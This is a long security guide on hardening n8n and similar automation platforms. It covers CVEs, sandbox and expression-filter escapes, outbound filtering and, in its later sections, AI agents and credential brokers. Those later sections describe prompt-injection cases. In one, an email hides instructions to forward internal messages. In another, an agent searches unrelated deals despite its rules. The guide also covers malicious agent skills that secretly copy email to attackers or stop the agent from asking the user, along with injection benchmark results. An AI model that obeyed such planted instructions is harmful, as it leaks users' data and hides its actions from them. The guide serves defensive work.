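CVE-2026-21893, a flaw in n8n's feature for installing community packages, let an administrator run commands on the server. GCVE's *n8n Vulnerable to Command Injection in Community Package Installation* (2026) lists every version from 0.187.0 up to the fix in 1.120.3 as affected. The flaw scores 9.4 under one version of the standard severity scale and 7.2 under another. The lower score seems closer to the real risk for most companies, because where community nodes are allowed, an administrator can already run code on the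 server by installing one. The flaw matters more where one company runs the server and another administers n8n, or where an attacker has stolen an administrator's login.

Many owners are slow to install fixes. In December 2025, n8n fixed CVE-2025-68613, which let any logged-in user who could edit expressions run code with n8n's privileges. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Actively Exploited n8n RCE Bug as 24,700 Instances Remain Exposed* (2026) reports that more than 24,700 instances on the internet were still unpatched in early February. In March, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaw. Owners who had upgraded only to 1.121.0 to fix Ni8mare were still vulnerable, because that release line didn't get the fix for CVE-2025-68613 until 1.121.1.

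GitGuardian found a similar pattern at the end of March, when 58% of the instances it scanned had at least one published flaw. An administrator should subscribe to n8n's security notices and treat critical ones as urgent.

### Attacks on Langflow and Node-RED

Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, has the same problem. It also stores keys for AI models and cloud services. Arghire (2026) reports in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* that on August 30, 2026, attackers began using CVE-2026-0768, a flaw that let them run code on a Langflow server without logging in.

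The security company VulnCheck detected the attacks on decoy servers it runs to observe intruders. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) reports more than 50 detections within a few hours and 360 by the next day. The attackers searched environment variables for OpenAI and AWS keys and tried to read the file where Langflow keeps its secret key, just as the barcode package read n8n's. VulnCheck has also counted more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three other Langflow flaws. The decoy detections show what the attackers were looking for, but not how many real companies lost keys.

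A built-in node in version 3.0.5 of Flowise, another tool for building AI workflows, ran text from its settings as code without checking it. The developers fixed this in the next version, but VulnCheck first saw an attacker use the flaw more than six months later, according to TechRadar's *Top open source AI platform Flowise hit by maximum-level security issue*. Up to 15,000 Flowise instances were reachable from the internet at the time, though many of them may have been up to date.

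The attacks on Node-RED relied on a missing login, not a programming error. Node-RED is an automation tool common in factories and homes, and its editor is open to anyone who can reach it unless the owner sets up a login. Knake (2026), in *After Supermarket Freezers, Factories Next?*, identifies the missing login as CVE-2026-58115. Siemens, which includes Node-RED in some industrial devices, had warned of the flaw in August and gave it a severity score of 10.0.

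On October 30, one of VulnCheck's decoys received a single request that created a workflow and ran it immediately. The workflow consisted of two of Node-RED's own nodes, one to start it automatically and one to run a command on the server. It downloaded a program whose purpose VulnCheck could not determine. Some later requests installed backdoors that survive a restart, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit critical Node-RED flaw to deploy Linux bot and backdoors (CVE-2026-58115)* (2026).

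The same address also tried flaws in several unrelated products, so the attacker was probably scanning the internet for anything vulnerable. Besides installing updates, Node-RED owners should turn on the login and keep strangers from reaching the editor. n8n's default block on Execute Command removes the equivalent node, which is a good reason not to lift the block for convenience.

### Which control stops which threat

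In the table, "disabling" means turning off all community packages, and "patching" means promptly installing n8n's own updates. "Stopped" assumes the company took the step before the attack. The ratings are judgments based on how each attack works, since nobody has tested all of these combinations.

| Threat to an n8n instance | Vetting extensions | Disabling extensions | Patching n8n | Closing the public API |
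|---|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious community node | Reduced | Stopped | Untouched | Untouched |
| A trusted community node that an update makes malicious | Reduced | Stopped | Untouched | Untouched |
| A leaked API token, with no software flaw | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Stopped |
| The Git node flaw, CVE-2026-25053 | Untouched | Untouched | Stopped | Reduced |
| The web form flaw, CVE-2026-21858 | Untouched | Untouched | Stopped | Untouched |
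| The package installer flaw, CVE-2026-21893 | Untouched | Reduced | Stopped | Untouched |
| A master key that someone can guess | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched |
| A stolen password for n8n's editor | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched |
| An email that tricks the AI agent into misusing its tools | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| A credential that a thief has already copied | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

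## Isolating the code that runs

Isolation limits the damage from code that gets into n8n despite vetting and disabling, such as a courier node that becomes malicious after an update. A sandbox limits which files, memory, network addresses and secrets a piece of code can reach. n8n uses several sandboxes that vary widely in strength, and none of them covers community nodes.

### Four kinds of boundary

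| Boundary | What it separates | What it costs | What code can reach if it breaks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter inside the programming language | Permitted functions from forbidden ones, within one program | Little computing power, but constant upkeep | Everything that program can reach |
| A separate process | Each program's memory, and its files too if it runs under another account | Some memory, and time to pass data back and forth | The rest of the machine or container |
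| A separate container | Files, settings and running programs, but not the operating system's kernel | Another image to run and keep up to date | The host and its other containers |
| A virtual machine | Whole operating systems, each with its own kernel | More memory and a slower start | The physical machine and its other virtual machines |

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls access to files, memory and the network. Containers on the same machine share one kernel, so a flaw in it can expose them all. To break out of a virtual machine, an attacker usually needs a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines, and that software offers far fewer ways in than a shared kernel does.

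The placement of an isolation boundary matters as much as its strength. Railway built several customers' applications on one virtual machine, so the virtual machine could not protect those customers from each other. Running code in a separate process adds little protection if the process uses the same operating-system account as n8n, because it can then open the same files.

The standard Docker setup protects the rest of the server but leaves community nodes in the same container as the credential store. A virtual machine around the whole platform would have the same weakness.

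*n8n Sandbox Escape* (Cohen, 2026) describes a flaw that let anyone who could edit a workflow run commands on the server. On a self-hosted instance in Docker, they could read the master key and the database without leaving the container. Cohen works for Pillar Security, which found the flaw and sells protection for AI systems.

The same flaw worked on n8n Cloud. Although n8n had blocked the metadata endpoint there and ran the container without administrator rights, the researchers could still locate internal services, including one that manages secrets. Cohen warns that an attacker might have reached other customers' data, but does not report that the researchers did so.

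### Internal and external task runners

n8n does have a boundary inside the platform, the task runner. n8n's *Set up task runners* explains how it works. When a workflow reaches a Code node, n8n passes the user's JavaScript or Python to a broker, a part of n8n that hands out tasks. A runner, which is a separate program, collects the task, executes the code and returns the result.

In internal mode, n8n starts the runner as a child process under the same account as n8n. n8n calls this "insecure by design" because code that gets past the runner's language filter has the same access as n8n, including to the stored credentials. n8n recommends internal mode only for isolated instances without sensitive data, although *Task runners* lists it as the default. n8n has deprecated internal mode from version 3.0 and plans to remove it later, so upgrading to 3.0 may not switch an instance to external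 mode.

In external mode, the runner has its own container, called a sidecar, next to n8n's. Code that escapes the language filter then runs in a container without n8n's database or key file. The administrator sets `N8N_RUNNERS_MODE` to `external`, starts the `n8nio/runners` image and gives both containers a shared secret to connect. The runner image must have the same version number as the n8n image. In queue mode, every worker needs its own sidecar.

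The second container is also one more thing that can break. In *PSA*, a thread on n8n's forum, a user reported that external runners crashed at startup after version 2.8.0, released in February 2026. As a result, every Code node failed. n8n had moved its images to a newer version of Node.js, but the runner image contained a component built for the old one. An administrator under pressure might then switch back to internal mode, which would run the code under n8n's account again.

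It is also worth checking that external mode has taken effect. In the thread *External task runners*, a user of version 1.120.4 had set it correctly, but n8n also started an internal runner and used it for Code nodes. In the log, the internal runner appeared as "JS Task Runner" and the external one as "launcher-javascript". Recent versions also log a warning at startup when they run in internal mode.

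n8n's instructions for external mode require the separate runner image and the changed setting, so running n8n in Docker is not enough by itself. OSV's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) gives n8n's official Docker image as an example of external mode, but administrators should follow n8n's instructions.

For further protection, n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends a runner image without a command shell, an account with almost no rights and a read-only file system. It also suggests a rule for AppArmor, a Linux security tool, to stop code from reading environment variables through the system's process files. These steps take little work for a company that already uses external mode.

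None of this applies to community nodes. n8n describes task runners as a way to execute code from the Code node, and Raj and Plate found no sandbox between a community node's code and the n8n runtime. Compass Security's *The Hidden Privilege of Automation Platforms* (2026), which describes a penetration test of a company network, likewise found that the isolation introduced in version 2.0 mainly covers the Code node. Community nodes therefore still run in the main n8n process or, in queue mode, in a worker:

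| Code | Where it runs in internal mode | Where it runs in external mode |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript or Python in a Code node | A separate process under n8n's account | A separate container |
| Expressions in a node's settings | Inside the n8n process | Inside the n8n process |
| n8n's built-in nodes | Inside the n8n process | Inside the n8n process |
| Community nodes | Inside the n8n process | Inside the n8n process |

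External runners would thus not isolate the example company's 3 community nodes. But they are another reason to replace a community node with the HTTP Request node. If the courier needs addresses in an unusual format, an employee can write the conversion in a Code node, which runs it in the sidecar with access only to the parcel data. The courier's API key stays with the HTTP Request node.

### Why the expression filter kept failing

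n8n evaluates expressions in its own process on the server, never in a task runner. For years, the main protection was a filter that analyzed the structure of each expression and blocked or rewrote anything it recognized as dangerous before n8n ran the rest.

In December 2025, n8n fixed CVE-2025-68613, which CISA listed in March 2026 as a flaw attackers were exploiting. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-68613* (2025), the flaw arose because n8n did not isolate expressions well enough from the rest of the program. The affected versions go back to 0.211.0.

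On December 21, Pillar's researchers reported another way to bypass the filter. n8n released a fix on December 23, and the researchers bypassed it on December 24. The filter had looked for forbidden names only where an expression used them directly. The fix made it check for one more way of writing such a name, but it still did not check names that an expression passed to built-in functions.

n8n released a broader fix in January and disclosed the flaw on February 4 as CVE-2026-25049. The Hacker News' *Critical n8n Flaw CVE-2026-25049 Enables System Command Execution via Malicious Workflows* (2026) reports that n8n credited as many as ten researchers. One of them, who had also found the December flaw, said the two could count as the same vulnerability because the second merely bypassed the first fix.

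Staicu (2026), in *CVE-2026-25049 Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE in n8n*, gives a different cause for the escape that Endor Labs found. n8n's developers write in TypeScript, which adds type declarations to JavaScript. They had declared that the function checking for forbidden names would receive only text. TypeScript checks such declarations when it compiles the program, then removes them, so nothing enforces them while n8n runs. An attacker could therefore pass the check by supplying a value that was not text and matched no forbidden name. JavaScript later converted the value to text, producing a forbidden name after the check. n8n's fix tests the value's type while n8n runs.

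Cohen says version 2.4.0 has the complete fix, but n8n's advisory lists versions before 2.5.2 as affected. Version 2.5.2 is the safer minimum because the advisory covers more than Pillar's finding.

Researchers found other gaps in the filter during 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical and High Severity n8n Sandbox Flaws Allow RCE* describes one that the software-security company JFrog disclosed in January, and NVD's *CVE-2026-65591 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes another. The security company Security Joes found a third in July while testing the fix for an earlier one, according to The Hacker News' *n8n Sandbox Escape Lets Workflow Editors Run OS Commands* (2026). The table lists them with the flaws already described:

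| Flaw | What the filter missed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | A path from expressions to the rest of the program | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 |
| CVE-2026-1470 | An obsolete language feature that still worked | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 |
| CVE-2026-25049 | Values that were not text, among other gaps | 1.123.17, 2.5.2 |
| CVE-2026-27577 | A direct reference to the running n8n program | A February 2026 release |
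| CVE-2026-65591 | Names that an expression computed | 1.123.64, 2.29.8, 2.30.1 |
| GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m | A short way of writing functions, and names passed to functions | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 |

Exploiting any of these flaws required permission to edit workflows. Many people can have that permission, because n8n gives new users a role that lets them build workflows. Compass Security points out that if a company connects n8n to its staff directory, much of the workforce may have it. An attacker could also hide the malicious expression in a workflow with a public web address, and anyone on the internet could then trigger it.

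The filter's developers had to anticipate every way of writing dangerous code, while an attacker needed to find only one they had missed. JFrog's researcher, quoted in The Hacker News' *Two High-Severity n8n Flaws Allow Authenticated Remote Code Execution* (2026), blamed subtle features of JavaScript and Python that let attackers get around even several layers of checks. Cohen recommends isolating the running code instead of trying to recognize every dangerous expression.

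n8n has since done that. n8n's *Expression engine* describes an engine called `vm`, the default since version 2.35.0 and, for the older 1.x line, since 1.123.73. It runs expressions in an isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine with its own memory. n8n stops an expression that runs for more than five seconds or needs more than 128 MiB of memory.

There is already some evidence that this helps. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86083* describes a later escape in which an expression could replace a built-in function that n8n used afterward. The escape affected only the old engine, `legacy`, and not `vm`. Administrators who chose `legacy` to keep old expressions working should plan to move off it.

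The isolate is still inside the n8n process, so a flaw in the JavaScript engine, or in the code that connects it to n8n, could expose the credentials again. Other strong sandboxes have had such flaws. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports two in Wasmtime, which runs code in WebAssembly, a format designed for isolation. One affected only ARM64 processors. Such flaws are harder to find than gaps in a list of forbidden names, but the owner still has to install the updates that fix them.

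n8n's editor, which previews expressions in the user's browser, still uses its own `legacy` engine by default. A malicious expression in a shared workflow could therefore interfere with the page of a colleague who opens it. n8n strongly recommends setting `N8N_EXPRESSION_ENGINE_FRONTEND` to `quickjs`, a sandboxed engine available since version 2.41.0.

### One Python flaw, two outcomes

The runners also have language filters, and researchers have escaped from those too. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* describes a flaw in the Python Code node, whose filter left some of Python's built-in objects accessible. A user who could edit workflows could exploit this to read files or run commands. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 2.10.1, 2.9.3 and 1.123.22.

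The same flaw could do more damage in internal mode, where an attacker could take over the whole n8n host, than in external mode, where the attacker might reach only the other tasks on the same runner. OSV's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026) describes an escape from the JavaScript runner with the same two outcomes and the same fixed versions.

For the example company, that difference could mean 24 stolen credentials or none. But an attacker on the runner might still read valuable data from other tasks, such as customers' emails if the support workflow passes them through a Code node. A company that handles very sensitive data in Code nodes could use a separate instance for that data, with its own runner.

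External mode does not protect against flaws outside the runners. JFrog disclosed the expression flaw together with one in the Python runner, CVE-2026-0863. In external mode, the sidecar contained the Python escape, which significantly reduced its impact, according to OSV. Code exploiting the expression flaw ran in n8n's main process in both modes.

The escapes continued after the February fixes. NixOS's *n8n*, a page from a Linux distribution's security tracker, lists another Python escape that let attackers run code in the runner container and was fixed in versions 2.17.4 and 2.18.1. The sidecar is useful because the filter inside it will probably fail again.

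### Why isolation needs outbound filtering

Suppose n8n ran the courier node in a perfect sandbox, with no access to the master key, the database, the environment variables or any other node. The node would still need the courier's API key and an internet connection to book a parcel, and the sandbox would not stop it from sending the key to the node's author.

A sandbox around each node would have stopped one of the malicious packages of 2026, the barcode generator that read n8n's configuration file and database. It would not have stopped another, the fake Google Ads node, because that node took only the credential the user had selected for it.

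Isolation therefore has to include outbound filtering, a network rule that lets a program contact only approved addresses. The courier node's list of approved addresses would contain only the courier's API. Such a rule would have blocked the fake Google Ads node from contacting its supposed license server, because that server did not belong to Google.

n8n's guard against requests to internal addresses does something different. It is a list of forbidden destinations, mostly inside private networks, and version 3.0 adds four address ranges to it. A thief's server on the public internet is not on the list. The hardening steps for task runners do not include an outbound rule either.

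The administrator has to enforce the rule outside the n8n container, where code inside cannot change it. One way is to give the container no direct route to the internet and connect it instead to a proxy, a program that forwards requests only to approved addresses. Software that ignores the proxy then can't reach the internet. The runner container normally needs to reach only n8n's broker, so its rule can be much stricter unless the company's own scripts call outside services.

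The firewall rule should also cover n8n's connections to internal systems. Many companies block office computers from logging in to servers directly, but Compass Security shows that an employee who can build workflows may get around this with n8n's built-in SSH node, which connects from the n8n server instead. If n8n needs only its database and the sales database on the internal network, the firewall can block its connections to all other internal systems.

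Such a list is hard to keep short for n8n as a whole. All the nodes share one process, so network rules can't treat the courier node's requests differently from the Google Ads node's. The list has to include every service that any of the 12 workflows uses, and the courier node could contact all of them. A short list is impossible if a workflow fetches whatever links customers send in.

The company could solve much of this by running the courier node on a second, small n8n instance with its own master key, one credential and one approved outside address. The main instance would send it the parcel details and receive a tracking number. If the node turned malicious, it could reach one credential instead of 24. The company would have another server to update and monitor, which is reasonable for a node it cannot replace but excessive for one that saves an employee ten minutes. Cohen similarly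 suggests separate instances with stricter network rules for AI workflows.

### How a thief gets past an outbound filter

A filter approves destinations, but it usually can't identify which account receives the data. The example company has to approve Google's addresses for its Monday workflow. If the approved list covers Google's services in general, a malicious node could write the stolen credentials to a document in the thief's Google account. The filter would handle this as an encrypted connection to Google, like the ones n8n makes every week. Approving only the exact host name of the Google Ads service would block this particular route.

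Services that store files, host code or deliver messages are the riskiest to approve, because anyone can open an account there and collect data. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could check which account a request uses. But it would also handle every credential in plain text, which would make it another target to protect.

Filters have flaws too. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, describes one in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. Researchers at AIR, an AI security startup, found that code inside the sandbox could send data outside the approved networks by misusing the way servers check digital certificates. Name lookups are another common gap, since a program may be able to hide data in the server names it looks up. The administrator should restrict lookups as well as connections.

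A malicious node can also misuse the courier's key without sending it anywhere else. It can book parcels at the company's expense, and every request will go to an approved address. Only narrow permissions and spending limits at the courier reduce that risk. To prevent theft of the key itself, a separate program can add it to each request after the request leaves the node, so the node never receives the key.

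### Permissions in browser extensions

Web browsers also run code from strangers next to valuable data, such as a user's open email and bank accounts, but their makers chose a different design. A browser extension includes a manifest, a file that lists the browser features and websites it requests access to. The browser warns the user about the more sensitive permissions and blocks access to features the extension did not declare.

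n8n has only a small part of this. A community node declares which types of credential it uses, and n8n checks that declaration when the node requests one in the normal way. There is no declaration for files or network addresses.

| | Browser extension | n8n community node |
|---|---|---|
| What it declares | Browser features and websites | The types of credential it uses |
| What enforces the declaration | The browser | n8n, but only for requests that go through n8n |
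| Files on the computer | Out of reach by default | Everything n8n can open |
| Data of other extensions | Separate storage for each extension | Shared process and shared database |
| An update that needs more access | The browser can ask the user again | No new approval |

Browser extension permissions have limits that would also apply to an automation platform. Many people accept whatever an extension requests, and some extensions request access to every website. If an update requires more serious permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. But a malicious update that needs only the existing permissions triggers no warning.

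The permissions also mainly control what an extension can read. An extension allowed to read a user's webmail can generally send the text to its author's server, because the author can set up that server to accept the request. A platform that copied the browser model without restricting outbound connections would have the same gap as a sandboxed node with a credential and unrestricted internet access.

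The closest equivalent for n8n would be a manifest in which the courier node declares one credential type, one outside address and no file access, and a separate process or container that enforces it. Verified nodes should lose little, because n8n's verification rules already set similar limits.

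## Giving an AI agent use of credentials without handing them over

Even if the example company vets, restricts and isolates all its community nodes, its AI agent can still misuse a credential. The agent reads email from strangers, and if the language model treats text in one of those emails as an instruction, the agent may act on it, using n8n's own nodes, approved addresses and a credential the company gave it on purpose.

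### How an email can redirect an agent

A fixed workflow uses a credential only in the ways its author specified. For example, a workflow that requests last week's advertising figures from Google every Monday will make the same request whatever those figures contain. An agent has no fixed script, so the tools it calls and the inputs it gives them depend on everything it has just read.

The model receives the company's instructions and the customer's email together as text, and can't reliably distinguish which to follow. Prompt injection, which NIST, the US standards agency, also calls agent hijacking, exploits this weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its Fable 5.1 model, gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user requests a summary of the inbox, the agent reads those instructions and may follow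 them. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without having to pick a victim.

In such an attack, the support mailbox's OAuth token stays in n8n's credential store, and the email provider receives ordinary requests from the usual server. Replacing the token afterward would not prevent a second attack, because the agent would use the new one in the same way.

Warning an agent about planted instructions does not reliably stop it from following them. Reco, a security company, planted a false routing note in a customer record that a Salesforce agent would read. The agent used Anthropic's Fable and had standing instructions to treat such records as data and flag any that contained orders. It still followed the note and searched for another company's deals, which were unrelated to the user's request. A search does little harm by itself, but the same trick could work on an agent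 that can send email or change records.

### Which permissions make the attack costly

Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user. For the support agent, the damage depends on what it can read and what it can do:

| What the agent may do | What an injected email could achieve |
|---|---|
| Read the current email and save a draft for an employee | A bad draft, which the employee can delete |
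| Read the current conversation and reply to the sender | A false promise or an offensive reply in the company's name |
| Search the whole mailbox and reply to the sender | Other customers' correspondence, sent to the attacker |
| Search the whole mailbox and write to anyone | The same, plus fraudulent email from the company's real address |
| Read other services' password-reset emails and reply to the sender | Control of those accounts |
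| Delete messages or mark them as read | A complaint or deadline that nobody notices |
| Query the sales database with its full password | Changes to any customer record, and theft if the agent can also send data out |
| Issue refunds with no limit | Payments until somebody notices |

Limiting what the agent can read is more useful than restricting its replies to the sender, because in this attack the sender is the attacker. If the agent sees only the current conversation, its reply can't reveal other customers' messages.

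The support mailbox's token lets the agent read and send any email, and the provider may not offer anything narrower. The company can instead limit the agent in n8n, where an agent's tool can be a whole workflow. A reply tool could accept only the text of the message from the agent, while the workflow fills in the recipient. An order-lookup tool could return a single order and send the answer only to the address stored with that order, so someone who forged a customer's address wouldn't receive it. The company should also move password-reset emails to a mailbox the agent can't open.

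The strictest design lets the model choose only from a fixed list, such as "delivery", "refund" or "other", and leaves the rest to an ordinary workflow. Malicious instructions in an email could then cause little more than a wrong choice. The agent loses much of its flexibility, so this design suits routine questions better than unusual ones.

### How often current agents fall for it

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models, most of them from 2025. Across 41 scenarios, participants wrote text for emails, web pages and files that agents would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline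 as read and leave the message out of its summary.

Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit for attacks with a single message. Participants could try again after seeing the agent's response, but the competition did not test attacks that build up over several messages in one conversation, which a stranger emailing a support agent could attempt.

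Newer models do better on attacks of this kind. Gray Swan, the AI-security company that ran the competition, tested Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks selected from its competitions, and Anthropic published the results in September 2026 alongside tougher tests:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's collected attacks, one attempt | 0.1% | Not reported |
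| The same attacks, up to 15 attempts | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Web pages with attacks developed against an older model | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |
| Programming tasks, with an attacker trained on the same tasks | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% of attempts |

The last row describes an unusually strong attacker, an automated system that had practiced on the test's 40 scenarios and could try each one 200 times. Without the safeguards, it succeeded only when Anthropic's cybersecurity filter had passed a request to an older model, Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A company choosing a model should therefore ask which other models might answer in its place.

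Of the collected attacks, those on agents that use tools are the closest to what the support agent would face. Fable 5.1 resisted essentially all of these, even after 15 attempts. Across all the collected attacks, the most resistant model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, against which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases. For most others, the figure was 24% to 53%. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, although Gray Swan ran the test. The differences are large enough that the choice of model matters.

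The figures also depend heavily on which attacks the test includes. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 in July. The same model's rate was 4.8% in September, when Anthropic's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Results from ordinary chat are even less useful for judging an email agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than directly through chat.

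Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts to hack it. He still advises against deploying an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed. The same standard is right for the example company because, although a resistant model makes successful attacks rarer, a single one could be expensive if the agent can issue unlimited refunds.

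### Agent skills that attack through instructions

An attacker can also reach an agent through a skill that its user installs. The skill's instructions are usually in a file called `SKILL.md`. Suppose the employee who builds the company's workflows uses a coding agent on a laptop that holds an n8n API token. A malicious skill could run a script that steals the token, or instruct the agent to misuse it.

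Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for such skills in two public registries. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills and searched the scripts and instructions for suspicious patterns, using a language model to interpret the written text. They ran each of the 4,287 resulting candidates in a container with fake credentials, recorded its behavior for up to 60 seconds, and manually reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious. They counted a skill as malicious only if two researchers agreed. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the collection, and the registries have since removed all of them.

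Most of the 157 skills were built for theft. The researchers found that 110 downloaded outside code without trying to override the agent's rules, and these often collected credentials as well. Another 16 tried to take control of the agent through its instructions. One email skill contained instructions for the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of every message without asking or telling the user. A skill for the chat service Slack prohibited the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

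A code scanner would find little wrong with an email skill whose only harmful part is a sentence in English. In the study, 84.2% of the individual problems were in `SKILL.md` files, largely because one publisher made 85 of the 157 skills from a common template, each imitating a different brand. Some of the problems in those files were commands to download and run a program, so the harm still came from code. Anyone vetting a skill needs to read both the instructions and the code. A quick look may not be enough, because one malicious skill was a copy of a legitimate one with only three added lines.

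The true number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157. When the researchers rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more in total. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not activated during the test. The researchers didn't establish how many of those would have done harm.

A much higher figure, 26.1%, comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, who analyzed 31,132 skills from the same two registries in December 2025. It counts skills with at least one potentially dangerous pattern, and about half of those had only minor problems. The table separates the groups and adds the confirmed cases from the January study:

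| Share of skills | What the researchers found | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | Only minor problems, such as dependencies without a fixed version | Carelessness |
| 8.1% | Ambiguous behavior, such as sending data to an outside address | Carelessness or malice |
| 5.2% | Serious warning signs, such as hidden instructions or scrambled code | Possible malice |
| 0.16%, in the January study | Harmful behavior when the skill ran, confirmed by two people | Malice |

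The 5.2% figure overestimates the share of skills that are malicious. When Liu, Wang and colleagues manually reviewed the 87 riskiest skills in their data, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23. Some of the others could have been honest tools that were badly configured. A careless skill can still hurt the company, for example if an attacker takes over one of its dependencies, but the usual remedy is to fix or pin it. If a skill is malicious, the company needs to replace every credential the skill could reach.

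Skills with scripts had problems more often (40.6%) than skills with only instructions (24.2%). A recent update did not indicate that a skill was safe.

### Secrets that agents write down by accident

An agent can also expose a key when nobody is attacking it. Because of a flaw, n8n's AI-provider nodes saved credential values from custom headers in a workflow's execution data. Custom headers are extra information sent with a web request, and they often contain a key. According to OSV, anyone who could see the execution data could read the saved values.

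n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.64, 2.29.8 and 2.30.1. An update can't recall values that n8n has already saved or that someone has exported. A company that used custom headers in these credentials should replace the keys and delete the old execution records. If it can't update yet, it should limit who can see execution data and stop using custom headers for these nodes.

Coding agents create a similar problem when they save permissions. Many ask before running a command and let the user approve it for future use. If the approved command contains a key, the agent may save the whole command, including the key, in its settings file. This is how some of the n8n tokens that GitGuardian found on GitHub ended up in Claude Code settings. Users can avoid this by keeping the key out of the command and the settings file out of the repository.

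Developers often move the key to an environment variable instead. This keeps it out of the saved command, but the agent can still read it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, found that many agent frameworks still recommend storing keys this way, without encryption. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare, reports an audit that found agents' credentials in startup scripts, workspace files and settings files that any account on the machine could read.

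In each case the software around the agent has the key, so it can reveal the key as well as use it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes giving the agent permission for particular actions while another program keeps the key.

### How a credential broker works

n8n already does part of this. The language model names a tool and supplies the inputs, and the tool's node fetches the credential and makes the request. The model normally never sees the key. But the node runs inside the n8n process, where a malicious community node can read the whole credential store.

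A credential broker is a separate program that holds the keys and makes requests on the agent's behalf. In *Caging the Agents*, it runs in a sidecar container next to each agent. A request to an AI provider goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the request to the broker's local address, without a key.
2. The broker checks the request's destination and size, and how many requests the agent has made.
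3. If the request is within the limits, the broker adds the provider's key.
4. The broker forwards the request to the provider.
5. The provider's answer comes back through the broker, and the agent receives it without ever having the key.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar broker. The agent refers to each secret by a placeholder that is useless to a thief, and the broker replaces the placeholder with the real secret only after authorizing the call.

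A broker can impose limits that the credential lacks. The example company's AI key works with every model and has no spending cap. A broker could accept only requests for one inexpensive model, up to 500 a day. For the support mailbox, it could allow replies but refuse searches, even though the token permits both.

These limits work only if the agent has no way around them. A coding agent may have its own tools for running commands and opening web pages that may bypass the broker. *aiAuthZ* proposes checking the agent's configuration for such tools and putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the broker. The company also has to remove every old copy of the key from the agent's machine, because the agent could use any remaining copy directly.

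There is little evidence so far on how well these brokers withstand attackers. The software in *aiAuthZ* passed all 58 of its own tests, which covered functions such as rejecting forged receipts. Those tests show that the software does what its developer intended, but an attacker may try something they don't cover. Jin and colleagues describe a working prototype and a plan for testing it against prompt injection. The basic idea is still useful because a program can't reveal a key it was never given.

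### What a broker cannot prevent

If instructions injected into an email cause the support agent to try to send a customer's address to a stranger, the broker receives a normal request to send an email. Unless a rule forbids that recipient, the broker adds the token and forwards the request. *Caging the Agents* acknowledges that an attacker who takes over an agent can still use the broker but does not obtain the keys.

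Some more advanced tokens work only for a program that can prove it holds a matching cryptographic key, so a stolen copy of the token is useless by itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this proof shows who holds the key, but not whether the model chose the action for an authorized purpose. The company still needs narrow tools and limits on recipients and amounts.

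A broker also collects many keys in one place, which somebody has to protect. For a small company whose agent uses only a few n8n tools, a separate broker may not be worth the extra work, because narrow workflow tools and a spending cap at the provider offer much of the benefit. A broker makes more sense for agents that can run arbitrary commands, because those agents could read any key on their machine.

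### The OpenCode Console breach

OpenCode Console works as a broker for teams of programmers. A team saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key there, and Console adds the key to each member's requests. Members can use the models without seeing the key, so none of them can leak it by accident.

On the night of October 16, 2026, an intruder got into an older OpenCode system, which may have exposed these keys. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the company was already shutting that system down. OpenCode emailed the affected users the next morning and told them to revoke their keys. By its count, these users, all of whom had linked an outside provider, made up 1.4% of Console users.

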